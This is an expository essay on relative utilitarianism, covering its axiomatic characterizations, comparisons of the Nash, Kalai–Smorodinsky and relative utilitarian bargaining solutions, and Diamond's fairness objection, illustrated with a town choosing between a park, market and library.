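The list omits the Pareto condition, but the indifference part of it follows from individualism and d'Aspremont and Gevers's version of monotonicity. We start with two lotteries p and q that everyone finds equally good, and imagine at first that people are indifferent among all lotteries. By individualism, p ∼ q. We then give people their actual preferences one at a time. Each person is indifferent between p and q, so by monotonicity p ∼ q remains true at every step. Society is therefore indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, and Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted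 sum of utilities for each profile. Non-triviality and no ill will exclude zero and negative weights. Each weight may still depend on the whole profile.

Next, we show that nobody's weight depends on other people's preferences. Suppose that a newcomer to the town is indifferent between all lotteries, and let W be society's utility function. When the newcomer forms preferences with utility function u, any two lotteries that are equally good according to both W and u must stay equally good for society. We can then apply Harsanyi's theorem again, as if W and u belonged to two people, so society's new utility function is aW + bu for some numbers a and b. Ann's and Bo's weights in W are both multiplied by a, so the newcomer cannot change the ratio between them. This ratio can depend only on Ann's and Bo's own preferences.

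Write g(Ann, Bo) for the ratio. With a third person, Cy, the three ratios multiply to 1:

g(Ann, Bo) × g(Bo, Cy) × g(Cy, Ann) = 1

If Bo's preferences change, the first factor, g(Ann, Bo), changes and the second must offset it. The second factor doesn't involve Ann, so the change multiplies g(Ann, Bo) by the same amount whatever Ann's preferences are. The ratio must therefore be a number that depends on Ann's preferences divided by a number that depends on Bo's, and these numbers can serve as their weights. The argument needs at least three people.

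We still have to exclude a planner who gives Ann less weight when she has "bad taste", and independence of redundant alternatives does this. Börgers and Choo give the clearest version of the argument. Suppose a swimming pool is a fourth option alongside the park, the market and the library, and the only other person who cares is a swimmer, who scores the pool 1 and everything else 0. Ann scores the park 1, the market 0.7, and the library and the pool 0. The market is redundant because Ann values it the same as a 70% chance of the park and a 30% chance of the library, and the swimmer is indifferent between all three.

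Suppose the planner favors people who like markets, and so gives Ann weight 1 when she scores the market 0.7 but only 1/2 when she scores it 0.2. The swimmer always has weight 1. Compare the park with a lottery that gives a 60% chance of the pool and a 40% chance of the library. When Ann scores the market 0.7, the park is worth 1 and the lottery 0.6, so society prefers the park. When she scores it 0.2, the park is worth 0.5 and the lottery still 0.6, so society prefers the lottery. This violates the axiom, because the market is redundant in both cases and neither the park nor the lottery involves it. Ann's weight must therefore stay the same when her score for the market changes. Since her weight depends only on her own preferences, the same is true in profiles without the swimmer.

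We can turn any preferences Ann might have into any others by repeating the argument. At each step, we change one option and leave a second at 1 and a third at 0. For example, we can reverse her preference between the park and the library by raising the market to 1, lowering the park to 0, raising the library to 1 and then returning the market to 0.7. Her weight stays the same at every step.

Each person now has a fixed weight for their scaled utility, and anonymity makes these weights equal.

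Dhillon and Mertens also show that the axioms are independent in a strong sense. For each axiom in the table, some rule violates it and satisfies the rest. Such rules are easy to think of for the first two axioms. The examples for the other five are Brandl's, two of them adapted from Dhillon and Mertens.

| Axiom | Rule that violates it |
|---|---|
| Non-triviality | Be indifferent in every profile |
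| No ill will | Reverse the ranking of relative utilitarianism |
| Individualism | Add the scaled utility of an imaginary extra person with fixed preferences |
| Anonymity | Count one named person twice |
| Monotonicity | Find the lottery with the highest product of scaled utilities, and weight each person by the product of the others' utilities there |
| Independence of redundant alternatives | Give people more weight the closer their preferences are to a fixed model |
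| Continuity | Give people more weight the more others share their exact preferences |

The product rule shows how much freedom remains without monotonicity. For Ann and Bo, the market has the highest product, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so Ann's weight is 0.5 and Bo's is 0.7. The weighted sums are then 0.7 for both the market and the library, and 0.5 for the park.

### Why the theorem needs continuity

When two people have the same preferences, the other axioms don't determine their separate weights. If a newcomer shares Bo's preferences, society's new utility function is some combination of W and Bo's utility function, and we can't tell whether the weight added to Bo's utility function belongs to the newcomer or is an increase in Bo's own weight. The rule in the last row of the table relies on this ambiguity.

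Suppose that under this rule someone with unique preferences has weight 1 and two people with the same preferences have weight 2 each. Bo's neighbour agrees with him about the park and the library but scores the market 0.51. All three residents then have weight 1, and the totals are 1 for the park, 1.71 for the market and 2 for the library. A lottery with a 60% chance of the library and a 40% chance of the park totals 1.6, so society prefers the market. If the neighbour's score for the market drops to 0.5, the same as Bo's, the two of them have weight 2 each. The totals jump to 1, 2.7 and 4, and the lottery's total rises to 2.8, so society prefers the lottery. The continuity axiom rules out this kind of jump.

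An ordinary continuity axiom would exclude relative utilitarianism as well. Börgers and Choo show why with two people and three options, which we can take to be Ann, Bo and the three buildings. Their scores now depend on a small number e:

| | Park | Market | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 + e | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 0.5(1 − e) | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 + 0.5e | 1 |

For every e above 0, the market comes first, the other two tie, and society has the same preferences over lotteries. It prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the market, whether the market's lead is 0.1 or 0.0001. At e = 0 the lead is gone, and society is indifferent among all lotteries. When e is below 0, the market comes last, and society prefers the lottery with the lower chance of it. So no ranking at e = 0 could be the limit of the rankings on both sides.

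In 1985 Graciela Chichilnisky proved that any other rule for expected-utility preferences that is anonymous and faithful to unanimous preferences must also be discontinuous in the ordinary sense. Dhillon and Mertens therefore had to find a form of continuity that relative utilitarianism could satisfy, so their axiom makes an exception for total indifference. The exception covers the case e = 0 but not the jump caused by Bo's neighbour.

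Dhillon and Mertens concede that continuity has little moral content of its own, calling it "only a test that some solution is unsatisfactory", as Dhillon reports. That seems right. We might well object to a rule that doubles two people's weights when one person's score changes by 0.01, but mostly because the rule gives extra weight to shared preferences, and the axiom is not about that.

According to *Trying to understand Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting*, the theorem requires at least three people and five options, so it does not cover Ann, Bo and the three buildings on their own. It also leaves open what society should do when all the people who care have either the same preferences or exactly opposite ones. Brandl's theorem leaves the same cases open. He shows that a rule that is totally indifferent in those cases and follows relative utilitarianism everywhere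 else would satisfy all his axioms.

### Dhillon's extended Pareto axiom

In *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1998) offered a way to do without continuity. She observes that many voting systems first combine preferences within smaller units and then combine the results. Her extended Pareto axiom applies the Pareto condition to groups. It divides society into two groups, each with a ranking that depends only on its own members' preferences. If both groups find p at least as good as q, society must too, and if one of them also prefers p, society must prefer p.

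Say Ann and Bo form one group and Cy the other. If Cy is indifferent between two lotteries, society has to follow Ann and Bo's joint ranking of them. That ranking can't depend on Cy's preferences, so the ratio of Ann's weight to Bo's can't either. Dhillon then multiplies three ratios, as above, and concludes that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences.

Her first theorem shows that the remaining rules all add people's utilities after dividing each person's by some measure of how spread out they are. The measure has to double when the utilities double and stay the same when we add a constant to all of them. The range and the standard deviation both have these properties, but dividing by the standard deviation would often give people different weights from those of relative utilitarianism. Dhillon's version of the redundancy axiom then selects the range. The standard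 deviation of Ann's utilities changes when she changes her mind about a redundant option, while her range does not.

Dhillon remarks that if any one axiom makes comparison between people possible, it must be anonymity, because anonymity rules out different scales for different people. But dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation also satisfies anonymity. Anonymity prevents the planner from permanently favouring particular people, and the redundancy axiom singles out the scale from 0 to 1.

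With only two options, everyone with a preference gives their preferred option 1 and the other 0, so relative utilitarianism amounts to a majority vote. Dhillon therefore presents her result as close to a generalisation of Kenneth May's 1952 theorem on majority rule.

D'Aspremont and Gevers included her theorem in their 2002 handbook survey, but Börgers and Choo published a counterexample in 2017. They say that errors in her paper affect both the main result and its proof, and they do not know whether anyone can repair the result. They also found a slip in the 1999 article. Dhillon and Mertens claim there that monotonicity makes each person's weight independent of other people's preferences, but two pages later they give a counterexample, the rule that gives extra weight to shared preferences.

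### The planner's exchange rate

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo keep the main ideas of Dhillon's proof and state them as conditions on what a planner chooses. They take two lotteries p and q between which the planner is indifferent, while Ann prefers p, Bo prefers q and nobody else cares. The marginal rate of substitution between Ann and Bo is then Ann's gain from having p instead of q, divided by Bo's loss:

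MRS(Ann, Bo) = (s(p) − s(q) for Ann) / (s(q) − s(p) for Bo)

Here s is the scaled utility. Since differences in scaled utility are differences in the chance of one's best option, the rate is how much of Ann's chance of the park, her best option, the planner would trade per unit of Bo's chance of the library, his best. It always equals Bo's weight divided by Ann's. If the planner is indifferent between the lotteries X and Y from the argument about equal claims, the rate is 0.1/0.1 = 1. If the planner gave Ann twice Bo's weight, the rate would be 1/2.

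Under relative utilitarianism, the rate between any two people is 1 in every profile. Börgers and Choo derive this from the Pareto condition and three additional axioms.

**Separability** requires the rate between two people to depend only on their own preferences. It rules out a planner who protects minorities by giving more weight to unusual preferences. Suppose Cy cares only about the market. X and Y both have a 50% chance of the market, so Cy is indifferent between them, but Cy's preferences still affect the planner's choice. If Cy wants the market, with scores of 0 for the park, 1 for the market and 0 for the library, Bo's preferences are further from Cy's than Ann's are, so the planner gives Bo extra weight and chooses Y, which Bo prefers. If Cy hates the market, with scores of 1, 0 and 1, Ann's preferences are the unusual ones, so the planner gives her extra weight and chooses X, which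 she prefers.

Marcus Fleming had used a similar axiom in 1952 to derive a weighted sum without lotteries. Harsanyi dropped it from his theorem three years later, although he argued in the same paper that it was plausible. He compared it to the Pareto condition, since both make social choice depend "solely on the individual interests directly affected". This is a good reason for the planner to ignore Cy when choosing between X and Y. It will not persuade people who want to protect minorities as compensation for being regularly outvoted. In their view, what happens to Ann elsewhere affects how much she should count here.

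**Invariance** requires Ann's rates to stay the same when she changes her mind about a redundant option. The axiom applies only when everyone else is indifferent among that option and two others, and Ann ranks it between those two, as in the swimmer example. It rules out the planner who gives less weight to people with "bad taste".

**Anonymity** makes the remaining fixed weights equal. Börgers and Choo need an unusual version of it. They admit only profiles that satisfy the independent prospects condition, and each person's preferences must be able to vary independently of everyone else's. Two people with the same preferences would violate the condition, so no preference possible for Ann is possible for Bo, and the two can never swap preferences exactly. The axiom instead requires that as people's preferences approach a swap, the planner's rates approach the swapped rates.

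Any preference profile in which nobody is totally indifferent can be approximated as closely as we like by admissible profiles, but the construction is artificial. Each person's scores consist of up to three 1s, one or two 0s, and other numbers chosen so that no person's scores can duplicate a combination of other people's. With n people, at most 5n options have a score of 0 or 1 from somebody. The proof needs n + 1 further options, so there must be more than 6n options. A town with 10,000 residents who aren't totally indifferent would need more than 60,000. Börgers and Choo say that only the factor of six is for mathematical convenience. The argument about ratios requires at least three people, and independent prospects require more options than people.

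They leave open whether natural axioms could single out relative utilitarianism for every possible profile. If the rates also had to be continuous, any two people between whom the planner's choices reveal a rate would have equal weights. But this would not show that Bo and a neighbour with identical preferences have equal weights, since the planner can never favour one of them over the other. Karni and Weymark's argument doesn't cover this case either, but Peitler and Schlag's theorems do.

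Börgers and Choo ask what we could infer about a planner who satisfied their axioms. They do not claim that a planner ought to satisfy them, or examine whether real planners do. Their theorem is therefore only as good an argument for the rule as the reasons for accepting the axioms, which they leave to others to provide.

### People with different beliefs

All these theorems assume that everybody agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a developer offers to build a park on the vacant site if a soil survey finds that the ground is wet, and a library if it is dry. Ann is 90% sure that it is wet, and Bo is 90% sure that it is dry. Each therefore thinks their favourite is 90% likely to be built, and both prefer the offer, which they value at 0.9, to the market. The Pareto condition then implies that the town should accept.

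But Ann and Bo agree only because they disagree about the soil. Ann prefers the offer only if the probability that the ground is wet is above 70%, and Bo only if it is below 50%, so they could not both prefer it if they shared the same probability. Philippe Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity. He had proved in 1995 that if the Pareto condition also applies to these cases, and society follows expected utility with its own beliefs, then society must copy one person's preferences unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same utilities.

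In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restricted the Pareto condition to choices for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. They showed that society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its beliefs a weighted combination of their beliefs. Their result, like Harsanyi's theorem, does not determine the weights. Brandl determines both sets with axioms that compare profiles. His rule averages the beliefs of everyone who is not totally indifferent and adds their scaled utilities. For Ann and Bo, the average belief is that the ground is as likely to be wet as dry. The offer is then worth 0.5 to each of them, or 1 in total. The market's total is 1.2, so the town chooses the market even though both residents prefer the offer.

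Brandl uses axioms similar to Dhillon and Mertens's. The most important change is to monotonicity, which now applies only to choices where the difference between a newcomer's beliefs and society's does not matter. He also adds an axiom to stop any one person from imposing their beliefs on society, and says it is an open question whether the theorem needs it. He follows the same route as before in the proof, showing first that the weights on a person's beliefs and utilities depend only on that person's preferences, then that they are constant, and finally, by anonymity, that they are equal for everyone.

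Equal weights are harder to defend for beliefs than for utilities. The market would beat the developer's offer whatever probability the town used, but other choices depend on the average probability, which gives a soil engineer's opinion no more weight than a guess. Without anonymity, Brandl's other axioms would allow the town to weight the engineer's beliefs more heavily than other people's while still weighting everyone's utilities equally. But the engineer's higher weight would have to be the same in every profile, so the engineer's beliefs would also count for more on questions unrelated to soil.

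## Bargaining: measuring gains against each party's best attainable result

The theorems so far concern a planner who can choose for everybody. A bargain needs every party's agreement, so what each party would get without one matters too. Economists who study bargaining often set 0 on each party's scale at that outcome, and some set 1 at the best result the party could get from an agreement. On these scales, relative utilitarianism means choosing the agreement with the largest total gain.

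### The disagreement point and the ideal point

A bargaining problem consists of the combinations of utilities that the parties could reach together, with lotteries allowed, and a disagreement point, which is the utility each party gets if bargaining fails and the least it will accept. Each party's best attainable utility is the most it could get from any agreement that everyone could accept. The ideal point gives every party its best attainable utility at once, which is usually impossible.

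Suppose that the town will build on the vacant site only if Ann and Bo agree, and that Ann finds an empty site exactly as bad as the library, while Bo finds it exactly as bad as the park. With Ann's score first, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The park gives (1, 0), the market (0.7, 0.5) and the library (0, 1), and no lottery over them gives both residents a score of 1.

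If a party has utility d at the disagreement point, v under an agreement and m at the ideal point, their scaled gain from the agreement is

g = (v − d) / (m − d)

This is the earlier scaling formula with the disagreement point in place of the worst option. The change can matter a good deal. For example, many labour contracts would be worse for a worker than no contract, but they don't affect the worker's scale because the worker would refuse them.

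Pivato points out that bargaining and social choice are mathematically equivalent, since we can turn a social choice into a bargain by treating an outcome that is worst for everyone as the status quo. He sees the difference as one of interpretation. Bargains usually involve a few people and need unanimous consent, while social choices usually involve a whole society and don't need it.

### Three ways to choose an agreement

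A bargaining solution is a rule that picks a result for every bargaining problem. The best-known one, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the result that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Nash therefore didn't need an ideal point to deal with arbitrary units.

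Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975, following an earlier idea of Howard Raiffa's. Their solution gives both parties the same scaled gain and makes that gain as large as possible. On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, we draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and take the last attainable point on it.

The relative utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of the scaled gains. Like the other two, it doesn't depend on the parties' units. Pivato notes that if it did, a party could improve their result just by declaring larger numbers.

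For Ann and Bo, the market has both the highest product, 0.35, and the highest sum, 1.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the market and a 1/6 chance of the library, which gives each of them about 0.58. Compared with the market, Ann loses about 0.12 and Bo gains about 0.08.

### A frontier on which all three differ

Peitler and Schlag compare the solutions on a smooth curve. The agreements correspond to numbers a between 0 and 1, and the two parties' utilities are

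u₁ = 1 − a and u₂ = a^(2/5)

We can think of a as the second party's share of a sum of money. The first party's utility is proportional to the money it gets, while each further dollar adds less to the second party's utility than the one before. Both get 0 if they fail to agree, and each could get at most 1, so these utilities are already scaled gains. As a rises from 0 to 1, the pair of utilities moves along the Pareto frontier, the set of results at which neither party can do better without the other doing worse.

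The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is where 1 − a = a^(2/5), at a ≈ 0.346. The Nash solution maximizes the product (1 − a) × a^(2/5), which peaks at a = 2/7. The sum (1 − a) + a^(2/5) peaks where its derivative, −1 + 0.4a^(−3/5), is zero, at a ≈ 0.217.

| Solution | Second party's share of the money | u₁ | u₂ | Sum | Product | Slope of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 0.654 | 0.654 | 1.308 | 0.428 | −0.76 |
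| Nash | 29% | 0.714 | 0.606 | 1.320 | 0.433 | −0.85 |
| Relative utilitarian | 22% | 0.783 | 0.543 | 1.326 | 0.425 | −1 |

The differences come from the slope. In a small move from the Kalai–Smorodinsky point towards the first party, the second party loses only 0.76 for every 1 that the first party gains, so the sum rises. It keeps rising until the slope reaches −1, where the loss equals the gain. The product stops rising earlier, when the first party's percentage gain equals the second party's percentage loss. The slope there is −u₂/u₁ = −0.606/0.714 = −0.85.

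This also shows why, with two parties, the Nash solution always lies between the other two or coincides with one of them. If the first party is ahead at the Nash point, the slope −u₂/u₁ is flatter than −1, so the sum is largest either at that point or further in the first party's favor. The point of equal gains lies in the opposite direction. For Ann and Bo, the frontier has a corner at the market, and the Nash and relative utilitarian solutions are both at that corner.

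*Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* turns this middle position into an axiom. When new agreements become possible, the lower of the two utilities may fall only if the sum rises, and the sum may fall only if the lower utility rises. For two parties, only the Nash solution satisfies this axiom and some standard ones, but for three or more, no solution satisfies them all.

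We can also read the slopes as weights. Maximizing the sum of the parties' scaled gains leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky point if we multiply the first party's gain by 0.76, and to the Nash point if we multiply it by 0.85. These multipliers vary with the frontier, whereas relative utilitarianism always weights the parties equally and allows their gains to be unequal.

All three solutions give the second party much less than half of the money, and the sum gives them the least. This happens because the second party is indifferent between 22% of the money for certain and a 54% chance of all of it. As with Ann's score for the market, this indifference may mean that a little money meets most of their needs, or only that they dislike gambling, which is a poor reason to give someone less money.

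### Shortfalls from the ideal point

We can also measure how far each party falls short of their best attainable result, instead of how much they gain over the disagreement point. On the scale from 0 to 1, a party with gain g has a shortfall of 1 − g. With n parties, the total shortfall is n minus the total gain, so minimizing the total shortfall maximizes the total gain. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (Baris, 2018) describes the relative utilitarian solution in both ways, as the largest sum of proportional gains and the smallest sum of proportional losses.

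The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution minimizes the largest shortfall, at least when there are two parties and they can use lotteries. If one party's shortfall is larger, the parties can reduce it by moving along the frontier in that party's favor until the shortfalls are equal. There are also compromises between the two rules, such as minimizing the sum of the squared shortfalls, which gives about (0.69, 0.62) on Peitler and Schlag's frontier.

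With three parties, equal gains can be wasteful. Suppose only the park and the library are possible, and Cy likes them equally and much prefers either to an empty site. A coin toss gives Ann and Bo 0.5 each and Cy 1. The largest shortfall is 0.5, and no lottery makes it smaller. To equalize the gains, the parties would have to take 0.5 from Cy without benefiting anybody. Peitler and Schlag define the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only for two parties.

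In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) observes that Nash's axioms lead to different results depending on whether the parties see themselves as gaining relative to no agreement or as making sacrifices relative to an ideal. To find solutions that are the same from both perspectives, he applies one of the axioms only to sets of agreements in which nobody gets less than their disagreement utility or more than their ideal. On the scale from 0 to 1, every such solution lies between the agreement with the largest sum of gains and the one with the largest equal gains. His argument therefore supports the scale, but it doesn't establish whether gains should be added or equalized.

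### Which results count as attainable

We have taken a party's best attainable result from the agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point, as Pivato does and as Peitler and Schlag do. Peitler and Schlag report that Baris and, earlier, Cao (1982) divide instead by a party's highest utility in the whole set, including results that another party would refuse. The two versions are the same when the disagreement point gives everybody their worst result, as in the examples so far, but otherwise they can differ.

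Suppose the town will toss a coin between the park and the library if Ann and Bo can't agree. The disagreement point is now (0.5, 0.5), so Bo will reject any agreement that gives him less than the market does. The efficient agreements that both could accept range from the market, at (0.7, 0.5), to a lottery with a 5/7 chance of the market and a 2/7 chance of the library, at about (0.5, 0.64).

Ann's best acceptable gain is 0.2 and Bo's is about 0.14. If we divide by these, Ann's scaled gain falls from 1 to 0 as we move from the market to the lottery, and Bo's rises from 0 to 1 at the same rate. The total is always 1, so the relative utilitarian solution is indifferent between all these agreements. If we use the whole set instead, each resident's best result is their favorite building, with a score of 1, so we divide both gains by 0.5. The market then has a total of 0.4 and the lottery about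 0.29, so the market is the solution and Ann gets the entire benefit of the agreement.

Peitler and Schlag argue that a fair compromise must disregard alternatives that somebody would never accept. This seems right for bargaining. Ann can't get the park without Bo's consent, so the park shouldn't affect how we measure her gain from an agreement. But the argument depends on Bo's power to refuse, so it doesn't support using the same scale when a government can decide without anybody's consent.

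### Axioms for the relative utilitarian solution

Nash derived his solution from four axioms. The result must be efficient, it must not depend on the parties' units or zero points, and it must treat the parties equally when their positions are symmetric. The fourth axiom requires that the chosen agreement remain the choice when other agreements become unavailable. It is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, like Arrow's condition, but it concerns removing options rather than changing people's preferences. Relative utilitarianism violates Nash's axiom because removing an option can lower somebody's best attainable utility and so change their scale.

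Baris keeps the first three axioms and replaces the fourth with one called weak linearity. Together, these four axioms single out the relative utilitarian solution. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, explains the idea as consistency over time. An arbitrator who doesn't yet know which bargaining problem will arise makes a plan that assigns a result to each possible problem. The expected result of the plan should be the solution to the expected problem.

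We can test this on Peitler and Schlag's frontier. Suppose that a fair coin will decide which party has the role with utility 1 − a and which has the role with utility a^(2/5). Before the toss, the parties' positions are symmetric. If they bargain at that stage over complete plans, all three solutions choose the best plan that treats them equally, and it gives each an expected utility of 0.663. If they wait for the toss and then apply a solution, their expected utilities are the averages of the two roles:

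| Solution applied after the coin toss | Expected utility of each party before it |
|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.654 |
| Nash | 0.660 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.663 |

Only the relative utilitarian solution gives the same result at both stages, because a sum of expected utilities is largest when the sum is largest in each separate case. Baris calls this solution ex ante efficient, unlike the other two. The advantage in this example is small, at less than 0.01 for each party.

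Pivato's 2009 article in *Social Choice and Welfare* contains two theorems that support the solution. The first is the one about equally bad dictatorships. Its reasoning implies that the market is better than the library, and so also better than the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, which has a 1/6 chance of the library.

The second theorem extends the example with the coin. Pivato imagines a person who expects to take part in a long series of bargains but doesn't know what they will be like. In each, she is equally likely to be the landlord or the tenant, the employer or the worker. Pivato regards any solution that depends on the units of utility as meaningless. This rules out adding raw utilities, which would otherwise maximize her expected utility. Among the remaining solutions, relative utilitarianism gives her the highest expected utility, so if everybody reasons this way at the start, they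 will all choose it.

The theorem assumes that the size of the stakes in a bargain is independent of the shape of the frontier, and that the average stakes are the same in every role. Pivato admits that this is fairly restrictive. Without these assumptions, the person would choose a weighted sum of scaled gains, with weights that could vary from one frontier to another. If employers usually had ten times as much at stake as workers, for example, she would want the employer's scaled gain to count for more. The equal weights therefore depend on assuming equal average stakes, which someone who doubts that people's ranges are comparable has no reason to accept.

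The parties may also regret their choice once they know their roles. In the coin example, the party with utility a^(2/5) gets a utility of 0.543 under relative utilitarianism but would get 0.654 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Pivato concludes that the parties would have to make irrevocable commitments in advance, with a heavy penalty for backing out.

Cao's contribution is less clear. Pivato lists Cao's 1982 paper among the axiomatic characterizations of relative utilitarianism. But Peitler says that Cao identified axioms the solution must satisfy and did not show that it is the only solution that satisfies them.

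Peitler gives his own characterization, which also covers bargains in which the parties cannot use lotteries. He replaces Nash's fourth axiom with a weaker one that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy. The axioms that distinguish the sum from those two solutions come from expected-utility theory.

### Getting honest answers

If a solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, nobody can gain by multiplying all their own utilities by ten. But Bo could still falsely claim that he finds the market as bad as the park. Pivato assumes that the arbitrator knows everybody's true utilities and concedes that this is false in practice.

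Peitler designs a procedure that gives the parties a reason not to exaggerate. Each party proposes an agreement and assigns every party a probability, which represents how good the agreement is for that party on the scale from 0 to 1. If all the proposals are the same, the parties carry out the agreement. Otherwise they vote one at a time on whether to accept the proposal with the highest total of probabilities. A party who rejects it receives a utility equal to their assigned probability in that proposal, and everybody else gets only the disagreement result.

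Suppose Bo proposes the library and claims that it is worth 0.3 to Ann and 1 to himself. His total of 1.3 beats the 1.2 of an honest proposal for the market. But the library is really worth 0 to Ann, so she rejects it and gets a utility of 0.3, for instance through a 30% chance of the park. Bo gets 0. If he had stated Ann's utility correctly, his total would have been 1 and the market would have gone to the vote. In equilibrium, everyone proposes the same agreement with the highest true total. This requires the parties to know each other's preferences well, since each must state how much an agreement is worth to the others.

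### Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth axiom with a condition called monotonicity. It requires that you not end up worse off when new agreements become possible, all the old ones remain, and the other party's best attainable utility stays the same. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a solution standard if it meets weak versions of Nash's first three axioms. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only monotonic standard solution, so relative utilitarianism must violate monotonicity in some cases.

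For example, a community garden that Ann scores 0.9 and Bo scores 0.4 could be added to the earlier bargain, in which the site stays empty if they disagree. Neither resident's best attainable utility would change. The garden's total is 1.3, so the relative utilitarian solution would move from the market to the garden, and Bo's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

| | Before the garden (Ann, Bo) | With the garden (Ann, Bo) |
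|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Nash | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.50 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.40 |

The Nash solution doesn't harm Bo here, although by Rachmilevitch's result it must violate the axiom in other cases.

The scales don't cause this violation, since neither resident's scale changes. Bo loses because the rule adds gains, and Ann's gain of 0.2 outweighs his loss of 0.1. Anyone who accepts such trades in general can hardly object to this one just because the garden is a new idea. In a bargain, though, the rule has a practical problem. If Bo knows the parties will use it, he has a reason to keep the garden from being proposed. He has no such reason under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because both residents gain a little when the garden is proposed.

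### Compromise without negotiation

Researchers have also applied scaled sums to cooperation between agents that can never meet. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents that live in different parts of a very large universe and cannot affect one another. If they make decisions in similar ways, one agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that others are cooperating too, so each may have a reason to advance the others' goals. Because they can't negotiate, each has to work out the terms alone. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld suggested that they all maximize the same sum of normalized utilities, with the variance of each agent's utilities as one way to set the scale.

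Treutlein agrees that the agents should all maximize the same weighted sum. If two agents used different exchange rates between the same two goals, they could usually achieve more of both by shifting their efforts. But he objects to choosing the weights by normalizing. In his example, two players both get 0 if each maximizes their own utility. The first player can give up 1 to give the second 3. The second player can offer nothing in return, because their only other action would lower the first player's utility by 3 and the second's by 1. The two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalizing by variance weights them equally. Maximizing the sum then requires the first player to make the sacrifice, but a rational player would decline because it would leave them worse off than without cooperation.

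Zero–one scaling over all four outcomes would not help, because both players' utilities also have a range of 4. The relative utilitarian bargaining solution avoids the problem by excluding every result that leaves someone below the disagreement point. In this example that excludes every kind of cooperation, so the players carry on as before.

Treutlein favors the Nash solution as the one agents might settle on separately. He thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution goes wrong when several agents have the same goals. Suppose three players can share one extra unit of utility, and the first two have the same goal, so whatever one of them gains the other gains too. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the unit to the pair's goal and half to the third player, as if the pair were one person. The Nash solution gives the pair's goal two thirds. Relative utilitarianism gives it everything, because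 it adds up the players' gains and anything that goes to the pair's goal is counted twice.

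## Adding scaled utilities or protecting the worst-off person

Some people accept the scale from 0 to 1 but object to adding the scores, because a sum ignores how the scores are spread among people. Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, offers a rule that ranks each option by the lowest score anyone gives it. If two options have the same lowest score, the rule compares the next lowest, and so on. Economists call this method leximin, and Sprumont calls the rule relative egalitarianism. The worst-off person here is the one with the lowest score, who need not be poor or unhappy.

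Both rules choose the market from the three buildings. The market has the highest total, 1.2, and its lowest score is Bo's 0.5, whereas the park and the library each leave one resident with 0. The rules differ once the town can use lotteries. No lottery over the buildings has a total above 1.2, so relative utilitarianism still chooses the market. Relative egalitarianism chooses the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, because its 1/6 chance of the library raises the lowest score to about 0.58.

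### Diamond's coin toss

The best-known argument against the sum uses a simpler lottery. Diamond (1967) made it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on an article by Harsanyi. Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, retell the example as a choice of who gets an indivisible good. Two people want it, and each has utility 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving it to the first person yields (1, 0), giving it to the second yields (0, 1), and tossing a fair coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The total is 1 in every case, so a utilitarian is indifferent among the three. Diamond objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

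Ann and Bo are in the same position if the town can't build the market. The park, the library and a coin toss between them each total 1. Relative egalitarianism ranks the coin toss first because its lowest score is 0.5 instead of 0. Many people also prefer the coin toss, and Ma and Safra mention Jon Elster's long list, published in 1989, of real-life cases that support this preference.

But nobody can strictly prefer the coin to both buildings and also satisfy expected utility. The conflict is with the independence axiom, an extended form of the fourth consistency condition from the beginning. It says that if p ≿ q, then for any lottery r and any probability α,

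αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r

In other words, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse their order. Now write P for the park, L for the library and C for the coin toss, so that C = ½P + ½L. Society can compare any two lotteries, so either P ≿ L or L ≿ P. Suppose that P ≿ L, and mix both sides equally with P. The axiom then gives

½P + ½P ≿ ½L + ½P

The left side is the park and the right side is the coin toss, so P ≿ C, and society can't strictly prefer the coin toss to the park. If L ≿ P instead, mixing both sides with L gives L ≿ C. The proof doesn't use scores or weights, so changing the scale or the weights in Harsanyi's sum won't avoid the conflict.

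### Whether society should follow the independence axiom

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) traces the dispute from Diamond through Sen's 1970 book to Harsanyi's 1975 response. Harsanyi argued that society has to be at least as rational as its members, and so must satisfy the independence axiom as they do. Peitler and Schlag take a similar view of their planner. Ma and Safra disagree because they think principles for social decisions should come from social norms such as fairness, not from how individuals choose for themselves.

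I find it easier to judge the axiom by looking at what happens after the toss.

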